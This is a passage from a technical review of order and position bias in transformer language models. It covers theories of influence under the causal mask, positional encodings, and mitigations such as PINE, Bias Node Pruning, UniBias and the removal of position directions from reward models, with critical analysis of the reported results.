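| 0.5 | 90.5% | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 30.4% | 19.4% | 50.2% |

In the last row, tokens 1 and 3 have more influence than token 2. The causal mask increases the influence of token 1, and the residual stream increases that of token 3 by carrying its vector forward.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived this U-shape for models that have not yet been trained. With random weights, attention is close to uniform, as in the example. For a long prompt and $H$ layers, the influence of a token at a fraction $x$ of the way through, other than the last token, is

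$$\rho(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{H} \binom{H}{r} \lambda^r (1-\lambda)^{H-r}\, \frac{(\ln 1/x)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}$$

Each term covers the routes on which information moves by attention in $r$ layers and stays in the residual stream in the others. The last token also receives a share of $(1-\lambda)^H$ from its own residual stream, which produces a spike at that position. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with 2,048 tokens of input, the measured influence of each position had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the formula's predictions. Removing the rotary positional encoding hardly changed the influence profile. Pretraining preserved the overall U-shape but added sharp spikes, some at boundaries between documents.

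Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, let $\lambda$ vary across layers and showed that the mask shifts influence towards early tokens, while stronger residual connections, or a positional encoding that favours nearby tokens, shift it towards recent ones. These results assume that a later token's attention is never distributed further towards the start than an earlier token's. In the models they tested, attention averaged over many texts met this condition almost perfectly.

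Their answer to the open problem depends on the sum of $\lambda$ over all layers. Influence still collapses onto the first token if this sum grows without bound as layers are added, as it does for any fixed $\lambda$ above zero, but not if the sum stays finite. Suppose $\lambda$ is a half in the first layer of the three-token example and halves in each later layer. Token 3 then keeps more than 46 per cent of the influence on its own vector, however many layers follow. This part of the theory retains boundedness assumptions like those of Wu and colleagues, and it likewise leaves out the MLPs.

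The theory is most useful for models of ordinary depth. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ in ten trained models and used it to predict how much each input position influences the output, using three collections of text. They defined the error as the average distance the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the text's length. The average error was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for attention alone and 0.60 with $\lambda$ fixed at a half.

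The fit is good, but it does not show how much of the profile comes from the architecture, because the values of $\lambda$ come from trained models, as do the attention patterns for models with rotary encoding. Chowdhury's result for random weights is better evidence that the U-shape can exist without training. Neither study shows that the U-shape causes wrong answers, and both papers state this limitation.

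### Positional encoding

Some positional encodings favour recent tokens by design. One of them, ALiBi, subtracts $m$ times the distance between two tokens from their attention score, so attention falls exponentially with distance in each layer. Over many layers, however, the causal mask still adds routes from early tokens. Wu and colleagues found that the combined influence, again without residual connections, peaks at a distance of about

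$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

tokens after $t$ layers. With $m = 0.5$, the most influential token is about 15 tokens back after 10 layers and 46 back after 30. Increasing $m$ moves the peak closer.

Llama and Qwen models use RoPE, the rotary encoding described in the introduction. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates the pairs at different speeds. If a query and a key point the same way before the rotation, the angle between them afterwards grows with their distance in the text, and their match weakens in proportion to the cosine of that angle. Wu and colleagues analyse the slowest pairs, on which models seem to rely most, and take a typical speed of about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. At that speed the cosine is still 0.88 at a distance of 5,000 tokens. It is 0.99999 between options 40 tokens apart, so this decay cannot produce a noticeable preference within a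 short list. The match in the faster pairs does change over a few tokens, and a trained head could use them to favour a nearby option, but that would be a learned pattern, which the decay argument would not predict.

The causal mask can also supply positional information without any positional encoding. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) identifies entries in the models' internal vectors that change steadily with token position. The next section covers attempts to edit these entries.

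### Recency in later layers

Measurements of trained models on short texts seem at first to contradict the theory of early influence. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) moved a ten-word window through eight texts and calculated how much each position contributed to the next-word prediction through each layer of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B. The last two positions accounted for about 30 to 40 per cent of the total in early layers and nearly 100 per cent in the final layer. Most layers gave the first two positions less than 15 per cent, although an even spread would give them 20 per cent. Scrambling the words barely changed these profiles, so they hardly depended on meaning.

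The scores seem to describe the vectors stored at each position. If so, the final figure has to be close to 100 per cent, because the model predicts the next word from the last vector alone. Read literally, the paper's formula adds up all the routes from an input word through a layer, but that would give the same result at every layer and could not show a change with depth. By the final layer, the last vector may contain much information from the first word. Rahimi and colleagues similarly note that recent vectors already encode what came earlier. Their results show where information is stored as it approaches the output, while the theories of Wu, Chowdhury and Herasimchyk concern where it came from, so a model can show strong recency by the first measure and primacy by the second.

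### What training adds

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, argue that order effects develop because training rewards them. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models trained to recall the whole list in any order recalled nearly everything but tended to start with the first item. Models trained to recall only the last few items showed a recency effect. Training on both tasks produced a U-shaped recall curve in the GPT-2 models, while the Llama model still recalled almost everything but started from either end of the list.

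The whole-list task gives no item more weight than another, so the training data alone cannot explain why models start at the beginning. Salvatore and colleagues therefore trained two other architectures on it. A recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and has no causal attention mask, showed strong primacy. T5, whose encoder lets every item attend to every other, was about equally likely to start anywhere. These results support a link between primacy and reading in order, but T5 also differs from GPT-2 in ways other than its mask, including its positional encoding.

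Large models can also show order effects without a mask. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, found that two Mamba models, which process text through a running memory without attention, recalled items at the start and end of a sequence better than those in the middle. Blocking a small set of slowly decaying memory channels at the first item sharply reduced recall of that item, while blocking random channels had little effect.

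Attention sinks seem to help transformers recall the start of a list. Salvatore and colleagues disrupted whole attention layers whose heads focused heavily on the first token. This removed the primacy effect and reduced recall across the list in the GPT-2 models, but had no significant effect on recalling only the last few items. Since the intervention affected whole layers, disrupting their other functions may have caused some of the damage.

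Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to find the item matching a query in a list of eight labelled items. Even when the right item was spread evenly over the list during training, the networks favoured early positions, and more so with more layers. A U-shaped preference for both ends of the list appeared only when the training data favoured the first and last positions and the networks had a positional encoding. The architecture may therefore bias the networks towards early items, and training data can strengthen this bias or combine it with a bias towards late ones.

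### Putting the passage after the options

The causal mask can also prevent an option's tokens from attending to relevant text that comes later in the prompt. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models reading-comprehension questions with the passage either before or after the question and options. Average accuracy was 69.3 per cent with the passage first. With the passage last, it was 54.5 per cent, close to the score without any passage.

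The mask hides a passage from the options above it, just as it hides a later question, so the final token has to compare the evidence with option vectors that the model computed without it. Ok and Lee tested this explanation by changing what the options could attend to:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Passage first: block attention from options to passage | 69.3% | 42.5% |
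| Passage last: copy in option vectors from the passage-first run | 54.5% | 60.5% |
| Passage last: repeat the options after the passage | 54.5% | 62.8% |

The two improvements are good evidence that the option vectors matter. Blocking attention lowered accuracy well below the passage-last score, which suggests that it also damaged the computation in other ways. Step-by-step reasoning, which adds tokens that can attend to everything before them, roughly halved the gap between the layouts. For Gemini 3 Flash, it cut the gap from 11.8 to 2.0 points.

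Comparisons between architectures give more mixed support. BERT and similar models, which have no causal mask, showed almost no gap, but their accuracy appears to have been near chance, so it had little room to fall. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter text-diffusion model that lets tokens attend in both directions within a block, is more informative. It also had almost no gap, whereas a Mamba model of the same size had a gap of 18.5 points.

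Moving the passage after the options lowered accuracy by 22.4 points when the right answer was A, 20.5 when it was B, 19.2 when it was C and only 9.9 when it was D. Ok and Lee attribute the smaller drop for D to its closeness to the passage, but the causal mask hides the passage from every option equally. Without access to the evidence, models may have guessed D more often, which would have limited the drop on questions where D was right. Because the letters stayed in order, such a bias could be towards either the letter D or the last position.

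### PINE: removing the order from the computation

If the mask and the positional encoding are the only parts of a transformer that register order, then changing both should make its output independent of order. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, do this with a method called PINE, which needs no training. The user marks the segments whose order should not matter, such as two essays or a set of documents. In every layer and head, PINE then takes these steps:

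1. Let tokens in each segment attend to all the other segments. Keep the causal mask inside a segment, where word order matters.
2. For each segment, calculate its attention to the others without positional encoding, and adjust for their length. This gives every other segment an importance score.
3. Assign new positions for the attention calculation. The segment doing the attending goes last, with the most important of the others nearest to it.
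4. Apply the positional encoding to these new positions and calculate attention as usual. Tokens after the segments, such as the final bracket, rank the segments by importance in the same way.

None of these steps uses the original order, and the initial token vectors do not depend on it, so no layer's output depends on it either.

In the worked example, PINE would give "(A) X, (B) Y" and "(B) Y, (A) X" the same log-odds because they contain the same segments in a different order, so the position effect $p$ would be exactly zero. The guarantee does not cover swapping the letters, which changes the text inside the segments, so a label effect $l$ could remain.

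Wang and colleagues tested PINE on the reasoning part of RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two replies. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The fourth column is the mean of the previous two, which is the accuracy random shuffling should give on average.

| Model | Better reply first | Better reply second | Mean of both orders | Shuffled, as reported | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
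| Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 43.3 | 57.2 | 50.3 | 48.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | 42.8 | 62.3 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 62.1 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
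| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

PINE beat the shuffled baseline for all nine models, by 7.1 points on average. But for four of them, the shuffled score is lower than the score in either fixed order, which should happen only by chance. Compared with the mean of the two fixed-order scores, the average gain is 3.6 points, the gain for Llama 3 8B almost disappears, and Qwen 1.5 72B does worse with PINE. PINE probably still improves these judgements, but by less than the paper reports.

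PINE raised Llama 3 70B's average accuracy by 1.2 points on questions with one useful document among 10, but lowered it by 2.0 points when there were 20 documents. It took about twice as long as normal processing with two replies and eight times as long with 20 documents. Blocking attention between segments and giving them all the same positions also makes the output independent of order, but this reduced Llama 3 8B's score on the reasoning test to 56.5 per cent, evidently because the model had learned to compare texts through the attention that was blocked.

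### Order effects without a causal mask

A model can be sensitive to option order even without a causal mask. In *Maya a1*, Khan and Logesh L (2026) studied Laya, a small model that reads a question and all its options at once, with attention in both directions. Laya scores each option rather than outputting a letter, but its rotary encoding still gives it information about the options' positions. When the researchers reordered the options of 951 questions, Laya changed its answer to 25.8 per cent of them.

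They then trained it further on 2,818 examples, with and without shuffling the options. A third version combined shuffling with a *parallel layout*, in which all the options start at the same position number and cannot attend to each other. To isolate position, they gave the models lists in which every option had the same description and the option names were assigned to places at random. The last three columns show the probability of the most favoured place divided by that of the least favoured, so 1 means no position bias.

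| Version | Answers changed by reordering | Identical options, list of 3 | List of 5 | List of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| Further training, fixed order | 11.4% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Further training, shuffled | 7.2% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Further training, shuffled, parallel layout | 0.5% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Training on shuffled options eliminated most of the answer changes caused by reordering, but the model still favoured certain positions when the options were identical. With three options, this bias was slightly larger than in the original model. Much of the improvement on real questions must therefore have come from better use of content. Average accuracy rose from 69.1 to 86.3 per cent, which suggests that fewer questions were close enough for position to decide the answer.

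Most of the 18.6-point reduction in changed answers came from the additional examples, and only 4.2 points came from shuffling. The share of changed answers ranged from 7.2 to 9.6 per cent over four training runs with shuffling, and from 8.6 to 13.8 per cent over three runs without it.

The parallel layout nearly eliminated the position bias with almost no loss of accuracy (86.0 per cent). It changed both the position numbers and the attention between options, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered more. When all 12 options were identical, the model still preferred certain option names, about half as strongly as the original model did. Khan and Logesh L used test questions that a language model wrote and filtered, so the accuracy figures may not be representative of harder questions. This matters less for the test with identical options, which has no right answers.

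### From long documents to four short options

The theories predict that the first and last tokens of the whole prompt have the most influence. In the tea-and-coffee prompt, these are "Question" (or a marker before it) and the final bracket, and neither belongs to an option. The last option therefore doesn't benefit from the spike that residual connections create at the last token. Chowdhury's formula predicts that influence declines steadily from the first option to the last. In a 24-layer model with $\lambda = 0.1$, an option halfway through the prompt would have about 1.5 times the influence of one three quarters of the way through. Attention in a trained model is far from uniform, so this figure shows only that the mask could matter even in a short list.

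Chowdhury also suggests that a smaller U-shape forms between any two boundaries that attract attention. If the line breaks around a list acted as boundaries of this kind, the first and last options could both gain an advantage. The evidence for these smaller U-shapes comes from 300-token extracts, but a four-option list may contain only a few dozen tokens.

Influence, like attention, is not the same as preference, because it can raise or lower an option's score. Suppose a model multiplies the first option's value by 0.6 and the second's by 0.4. If both options have a value of 1, the first scores higher (0.6 against 0.4), but if both have a value of −1, the second does (−0.4 against −0.6). A constant advantage in influence for the first option would therefore produce primacy among good options and recency among bad ones, the pattern Yin and colleagues found with colours and CVs. None of these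 studies tested that explanation, and it does not account for the models that preferred the middle of three options.

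## Pruning weights, masking components and removing position directions

PINE removes order effects by changing the attention calculation in every layer, which slows the model considerably. Other researchers make much smaller edits by deleting a few of a model's weights, switching off individual heads and neurons, or removing the part of an internal vector that represents position. These edits add almost no computation when the model runs, but they work only if the researchers have correctly identified what to remove.

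### Pruning the output matrix

Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, edit the last step of the model, where an output matrix $W$ turns the final vector into logits. Each row of $W$ belongs to one entry of the final vector and determines how much that entry adds to the logit of every token in the vocabulary. Their method, Bias Node Pruning, sets some rows to zero:

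1. Take 32 questions with known answers and present each one with its options in many different orders.
2. Save the model's internal vector each time, and separate the runs it got right from those it got wrong.
3. Subtract the average "right" vector from the average "wrong" vector, then average the results over the questions. This gives a bias vector $b$.
4. Score each entry $i$ by $b_i \sum_t W_{i,t}$, where the sum covers every token $t$ in the vocabulary.
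5. Set the highest-scoring rows to zero: 32 rows in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and 128 in Bloomz-7B.

A question's content is the same in every order, so the difference between right and wrong runs should reflect the order, though it may also reflect anything else that distinguishes wrong answers, such as lower confidence. The researchers use only questions that the model answers correctly in half to two thirds of the orders. A model that outputs the same letter in every order is right a quarter of the time, so the questions with the most extreme bias never contribute to $b$.

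The score in step 4 is also a poor guide to which rows favour a letter. It sums an entry's effects on all the tokens' logits, but adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. An entry that raises every logit by 2 gets a very high score without changing any probability, whereas one that raises "D" by 1 and lowers "A" by 1 scores zero.

Choi and colleagues found that a bias vector from one dataset worked at least as well on another, and they take this as evidence that the vector captures a general bias. The result may also arise because the choice of rows depends mostly on $\sum_t W_{i,t}$, which is the same for every dataset. Pruning the rows with the largest sums, without using a bias vector, would test this.

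### What the extra option contributes

The same paper introduces Auxiliary Option Injection, which adds "I don't know" to the options in the prompt, then selects the original option with the highest probability. The idea comes from the finding that models are most biased on questions they get wrong, and from surveys, where such an option can improve the data.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, with a bias measure in brackets. The measure is $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of correct answers at letter $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of the model's choices at that letter. It is zero when the two distributions match. MMLU-Redux is a corrected subset of MMLU.

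| Model and test | Unchanged | Pruning only | Extra option only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, ARC-Challenge | 52.3 (0.494) | 56.7 (0.302) | 60.7 (0.231) | 65.3 (0.124) |
| Llama-3, MMLU-Redux | 41.8 (0.589) | 43.1 (0.501) | 47.3 (0.321) | 48.3 (0.288) |
| Llama-3, CommonsenseQA | 65.4 (0.095) | 66.6 (0.074) | 67.4 (0.065) | 68.1 (0.049) |
| Bloomz, ARC-Challenge | 43.9 (0.283) | 46.8 (0.191) | 48.9 (0.147) | 48.8 (0.088) |
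| Bloomz, MMLU-Redux | 28.0 (0.661) | 31.0 (0.326) | 29.5 (0.456) | 32.0 (0.205) |
| Bloomz, CommonsenseQA | 58.5 (0.136) | 61.4 (0.083) | 64.2 (0.060) | 64.9 (0.052) |
| Mistral, ARC-Challenge | 67.4 (0.040) | 67.2 (0.040) | 69.8 (0.019) | 69.5 (0.019) |
| Mistral, MMLU-Redux | 46.4 (0.186) | 46.4 (0.186) | 48.6 (0.139) | 48.6 (0.140) |
| Mistral, CommonsenseQA | 63.6 (0.042) | 63.7 (0.041) | 66.8 (0.016) | 66.8 (0.016) |

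On average, pruning alone raised accuracy by 1.7 points, the extra option alone by 4.0, and the two together by 5.0. Most of the combined gain therefore comes from adding the option to the prompt, which requires no access to the model's weights. With Claude 3 Haiku, the extra option raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 36.4 to 47.0 per cent but slightly lowered it on MMLU-Redux. The option's wording also matters, as Llama-3 scored only 42.4 per cent on MMLU-Redux when the extra option was "None of the above".

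Pruning had almost no effect on Mistral, probably because the 32 rows contributed little to the differences between its letter logits. Mistral was less biased than the other models to begin with, but this explains at most part of the result, because its bias on MMLU-Redux was about twice that of Llama-3 on CommonsenseQA, where pruning did help.

Some of the bias in Llama-3 may have come from the way the researchers read its answers. For each letter, they added the logits of two tokens, the letter alone and the letter with a space before it. Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a form that the model would almost never output counts as much as the one it would. In a separate test, they let the model write a reply and matched the text to the options. Without pruning or an extra option, Llama-3 then scored 65.7 per cent on ARC-Challenge with a bias of 0.007, slightly better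 than when the researchers used both remedies and read the answers from logits. The same was true on the other two benchmarks. But with written replies, Mistral's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 67.4 to 55.2 per cent.

### Masking neurons and heads

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, switch off neurons and attention heads that push towards the same answer on every question. They use the logit lens to read what each component adds to the logits of the answer labels, and call it biased if it meets three conditions:

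- its total contribution to the labels' logits is large;
- it adds more to some labels than to others;
- its contribution hardly changes from question to question.

For a neuron with activation $m$, the last condition is

$$\frac{\sigma(m)}{\mu(m)} < \theta$$

where $\sigma$ and $\mu$ are the standard deviation and mean over a sample of questions and $\theta$ is a threshold. This condition helps to protect content-driven choices, because a nearly constant push towards "A" cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Yang and colleagues' path patching has no such safeguard. The printed formula for the second condition adds up signed deviations from the mean, which always gives zero, so the researchers presumably used absolute or squared deviations.

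Zhou and colleagues search for the thresholds using 20 questions per label, or 80 for a four-option test. They try many combinations and keep the one that brings the labels' average logits closest to equal. They need the right answers only to balance the sample, and about 40 questions per label without known answers also work. They then set the selected components to zero, which adds no computing time when the model answers.

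In Llama-2 7B, the MLP neurons together favoured the letter "A", while one attention head gave most weight to the first option, even when Zhou and colleagues reordered the options. They interpret the first result as label bias and the second as position bias. This is consistent with the two biases having separate sources, though the evidence for the head is its attention pattern and its direct contribution to the logits.

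The table gives accuracy in per cent with one worked example per label in the prompt. Contextual calibration, an earlier correction, estimates a model's preference from a prompt without content and adjusts the output probabilities.

| Method | Llama-2 7B, ARC | Llama-2 7B, MMLU | Llama-2 13B, ARC | Llama-2 13B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 51.90 | 41.73 | 66.54 | 53.53 |
| Contextual calibration | 53.10 | 43.72 | 64.33 | 50.84 |
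| Mask neurons only | 51.92 | 42.62 | – | – |
| Mask heads only | 53.00 | 44.67 | – | – |
| Mask both | 53.10 | 44.83 | 66.81 | 53.55 |

On the two multiple-choice tests, masking helped the smaller model a little and the larger one hardly at all. Nearly all of that gain came from masking attention heads. Across all 12 tasks, the average gain was about 3 points for each model, but much of it came from tasks such as classifying film reviews. Zhou and colleagues report accuracy on the multiple-choice tests but not how often the models chose each letter, so their results do not show how much selection bias fell.

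They also masked a fixed set of eight heads that often met the conditions on different tasks. This raised Llama-2 7B's MMLU accuracy to 44.20 per cent. One of the eight, head 31 in layer 18, appears to be one of the two strongest heads in Yang and colleagues' study, where it seemed to select the answer rather than add a constant bias. The two studies used different prompts, so the head may play a different role in each.

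### Scaling one entry of the residual stream

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) identified the entries of the residual stream that change steadily with a token's position. *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, the revised version of their paper, describes how to edit one of these entries.

The researchers first showed that positional information in the residual stream affects what a model retrieves. They had Mistral-7B find one pair in a list of 50 key-value pairs. In layers 2 to 8, they stopped the target pair from attending to anything before it, as if it came first. Retrieval accuracy improved, and later layers attended to the target more. When the target was in the middle of the list, attention to it rose almost to the level for the first pair. Giving the target the positional encoding of the last pair helped less.

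To find an entry to edit, Yu and colleagues average the model's vectors over 2,000 random strings of 1,000 tokens. Among the entries that change steadily in more than a quarter of the layers, they keep the ten that change most smoothly. They use 100 retrieval prompts to choose the best of these and the factor to multiply it by (0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1). The search takes about 10 minutes, whereas testing every entry in a 7-billion-parameter model would take nearly three days. They scale the chosen entry only in middle layers and only when calculating the last token's attention, because broader changes made the models unstable.

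With 140 pairs, average retrieval accuracy rose from 82.3 to 97.5 per cent for Gemma 7B but fell from 71.0 to 53.9 per cent for Llama-2 13B. Most of the gains came when the target was in the middle or near the end. When the target came first, accuracy sometimes fell, as it did for Llama-2 7B, from 77.6 to 63.6 per cent. A factor above 1 shifted attention towards the start of the list and a negative factor shifted it towards the end, so this entry influences the direction of the bias.

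Yu and colleagues did not move the right answers to different positions or otherwise test whether the method reduces sensitivity to option order. MMLU scores stayed almost the same, at 48.2 and 48.4 per cent for Vicuna-7B, which suggests that the edit does little harm. There is also little reason to expect a large effect on four short options. The search smooths over windows of 100 tokens and ignores the first 30, so it would miss changes within such a list.

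A follow-up, *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling* (2026), adjusts the positional encoding by a different amount in each layer. This method raised Vicuna's average accuracy on key-value retrieval by 11.2 per cent, and scaling factors chosen on one document task also worked on other long-text tests. These results also concern retrieval from long inputs, and Yu and colleagues note that newer models such as Qwen2.5 already do such tasks almost perfectly.

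### Removing "the selected answer is at position P"

A position can also correspond to a direction made up of many entries. Tang and colleagues found such directions in models that write multiple-choice questions. They took 200 questions where the right answer was at A and added a vector meant to move it to B. The effect of this vector grew with its strength, whereas random vectors of the same length moved only 8 to 10 per cent of the answers, even at high strength.

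Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, remove position directions from reward models. A reward model gives a reply a single score, which developers use to train other models. To test one on a multiple-choice question, the researchers had it score four replies of the form "The answer is B. coffee" and counted the highest score as its choice. The method has three steps:

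1. On at least 500 questions per dataset, place the right answer at each position and save the final vector $h$ at the end of the right reply.
2. For each position $P$, subtract the average vector for right answers elsewhere from the average for right answers at $P$. Adjust the resulting directions so that they are perpendicular and have length 1.
3. Remove these directions from every new vector before the model calculates the reward:

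$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \sum_k (p_k \cdot h)\,p_k$$

The four differences span only three dimensions because they compare four averages with each other. Removing those dimensions makes the average vector for a correct answer the same at every position in the sample.

The next table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across positions A to D, in percentage points, before and after the removal. GSM8K-MC is a multiple-choice version of a school mathematics test. The last column shows how well a linear classifier could predict the position from the final vector before and after removing one direction, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

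| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | PlausibleQA | MMLU | BigBench | Readability of position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 → 4.3 | 26.7 → 2.7 | 15.0 → 7.7 | 19.8 → 10.9 | 0.653 → 0.516 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 → 16.0 | 14.3 → 13.5 | 1.4 → 1.5 | 6.1 → 6.9 | 0.889 → 0.511 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 → 6.4 | 9.2 → 6.8 | 2.0 → 2.0 | 2.4 → 2.2 | 0.935 → 0.524 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 → 7.9 | 10.8 → 8.0 | 5.3 → 4.2 | 6.1 → 7.5 | 0.888 → 0.539 |
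| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 → 7.7 | 5.9 → 5.9 | 0.8 → 0.9 | 3.8 → 3.8 | 0.642 → 0.516 |

The method greatly reduced bias in DeBERTa, the oldest model, but had much less effect on the others. In some cases there was little bias to remove, such as for Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU, but Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's spread on GSM8K-MC stayed at 16 points.

Fein and colleagues suggest that smaller or differently trained models may encode a bias along several directions. This fits the length bias of Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, which was still readable after they removed one direction. It fits the model's position bias less well, because readability fell almost to chance. But that measure covers only the position that was easiest to read, so information about the other positions could remain.

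A more likely explanation is that position affects the reward before the final layer. The projection can cancel a fixed bonus for every reply that names option A, but it can't correct errors that arise when earlier layers compare the options less accurately because of their positions. By the final layer, those errors are part of the model's estimate of how good the reply is, so they remain even if the vector contains no information about position. Removing position directions from earlier layers would test this explanation.

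DeBERTa may also have improved so much because it made little use of content. It scored 26.4 per cent on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models on which guessing would score about 25 per cent. When choosing between two mathematics answers of similar length, it was right 49.5 per cent of the time. If a model chooses mostly by position, removing that influence can leave it choosing almost at random, with nearly equal accuracy at every position. A smaller spread therefore does not show that the model now chooses by content.

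In a repeat of the test, the options appeared in a sentence without letters, so the order effects there are position bias alone. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first. On GSM8K questions, DeBERTa's accuracy gap between first and last place fell from 37.2 to 8.7 points, and Skywork-Llama-8B's fell from 24.3 to 19.1. On MMLU, DeBERTa's gap barely changed, and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's rose from 3.3 to 5.5 points.

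Removing the multiple-choice position directions changed the newer models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than 1 point, but lowered DeBERTa's by 2.1 points. It also reduced the average difference between the rewards that Skywork-Qwen-8B gave to good and bad replies from 10.68 to 6.94. Fein and colleagues take such reductions as a sign that misleading signals have been removed. But the directions came from right answers in lettered lists, and ordinary replies have no position in a list, so the directions probably also carry information about quality.

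The method would need a change to work on a language model that answers with a letter. In an ordinary list, the direction for "the answer is at B" also helps make the model output "B", so removing it near the output would delete the answer. One possible change is to subtract only the average amount along each direction, which would preserve the differences between questions.

### Comparing the edits

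The studies use different models and measures of bias, so the table compares what each edit requires and achieved but cannot rank them.

| Method | What changes | Data needed | Effect on bias | Effect on accuracy | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias Node Pruning | 32 or 128 rows of the output matrix | 32 questions with answers, in many orders | Divergence from the answer key down 15–51% in Llama-3 and Bloomz, 0–2% in Mistral | −0.2 to +4.4 points | Llama-3-8B, Bloomz-7B, Mistral-7B |
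| Auxiliary Option Injection | the prompt | none | Same measure down 25–62% | +1.5 to +8.4 points | the same three; also Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet, with written replies |
| UniBias | neurons and heads with a constant push | 20 questions per label | not reported for letters | 0 to +3.1 points on ARC and MMLU | Llama-2 7B and 13B; also GPT-J and GPT-2 XL |
| Scaling one entry | one position-related entry, in middle layers | random strings and 100 retrieval prompts | not tested on option order | about +0.1 points on MMLU; −17.1 to +15.2 on retrieval | eight models with 7 to 30 billion parameters |
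| Removing position directions | the final vector of a reward model | 500 questions per dataset, or 1,172 for BigBench | Spread on GSM8K-MC down 23.4 points in DeBERTa; between −2.9 and +0.1 in the others | −2.1 to +0.1 points on RewardBench 2 | five reward models |

### When to correct the output or permute the options

If a component adds the same amounts to the letters' logits on every question, masking it subtracts a constant from each letter's logit. PriDe makes the same kind of correction without changing the model. In that case PriDe is better, because it requires no search for components and cannot damage the model's other abilities. Masking has an advantage only if the component also affects later layers in ways that vary between questions.

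Permuting the options is better when a few choices matter a great deal, or when the bias changes from question to question. It also works on closed models, but it requires several runs per question.

Reasoning may make any repair unnecessary. When Li and colleagues gave models five worked examples with reasoning in English, the gap between the best and worst answer positions was 1.0 to 1.7 points for the five largest Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. But the gap was 8.1 points for GPT-5.2, so even a strong model is worth testing with the exact prompt it will receive.

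Another option is to train the model to answer consistently across option orders. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, warn that pruning and masking may remove useful features along with the bias. They instead train a model on each question in five orders, four rotations and one reversal. An answer earns one reward for being right and another for matching the option the model chose most often across the orders. The training compares each answer's reward with the average over all five orders, so the model gains little from doing well only in a favourable order. The method outperformed baselines including PriDe and UniBias, but the reward for matching also encourages a model to repeat the same wrong option.

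Editing a model's internals makes most sense when the model must answer in a single run and a constant correction to its output is not enough. The edit has to act on the step where position changes how the model judges an option. Bias Node Pruning and the removal of position directions both act after that step, which may be why they had little effect on some models.

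## Checking that content still drives the choice after an intervention

An intervention can lower a bias score by removing the influence of position and labels, or by weakening everything that affects the answer, including the options' content. In the worked example, the effects on the log-odds of X were 0.4 for content, 0.7 for position and 0.3 for label. Suppose a selective ablation leaves content at 0.4 but cuts position to 0.1 and label to 0, while a blunt ablation shrinks all three effects to a tenth. In the two ordinary prompts, where A comes before B, the log-odds of X are then:

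| Model | X first | X second | Gap | Probability of X, first and second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.4 | −0.6 | 2.0 | 80%, 35% |
| Selective ablation | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 62%, 57% |
| Blunt ablation | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.2 | 53%, 49% |

Both ablations cut the gap by 90 per cent. After the selective ablation, the model prefers X in both orders. After the blunt ablation, its top-scoring answer still changes with the order, as it did before, and it gives the two options nearly equal probability.

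Dividing the content effect by the combined bias $p + l$ distinguishes the selective ablation from the blunt one. The ratio rises from 0.4 in the unmodified model to 4 after the selective ablation, but stays at 0.4 after the blunt one. The ratio can mislead too. An edit that left the bias alone and multiplied the content effect by ten would also give 4, and would raise the probability of choosing X in the absence of bias from 60 to 98 per cent. An edit that reversed the content effect to −0.4 and left a position effect of 0.1 would give log-odds of −0.3 and −0.5. The gap would again be 0.2 and the choice would be stable, but the model would now choose Y. Reports should therefore include the size and sign of the content effect alongside the gap.

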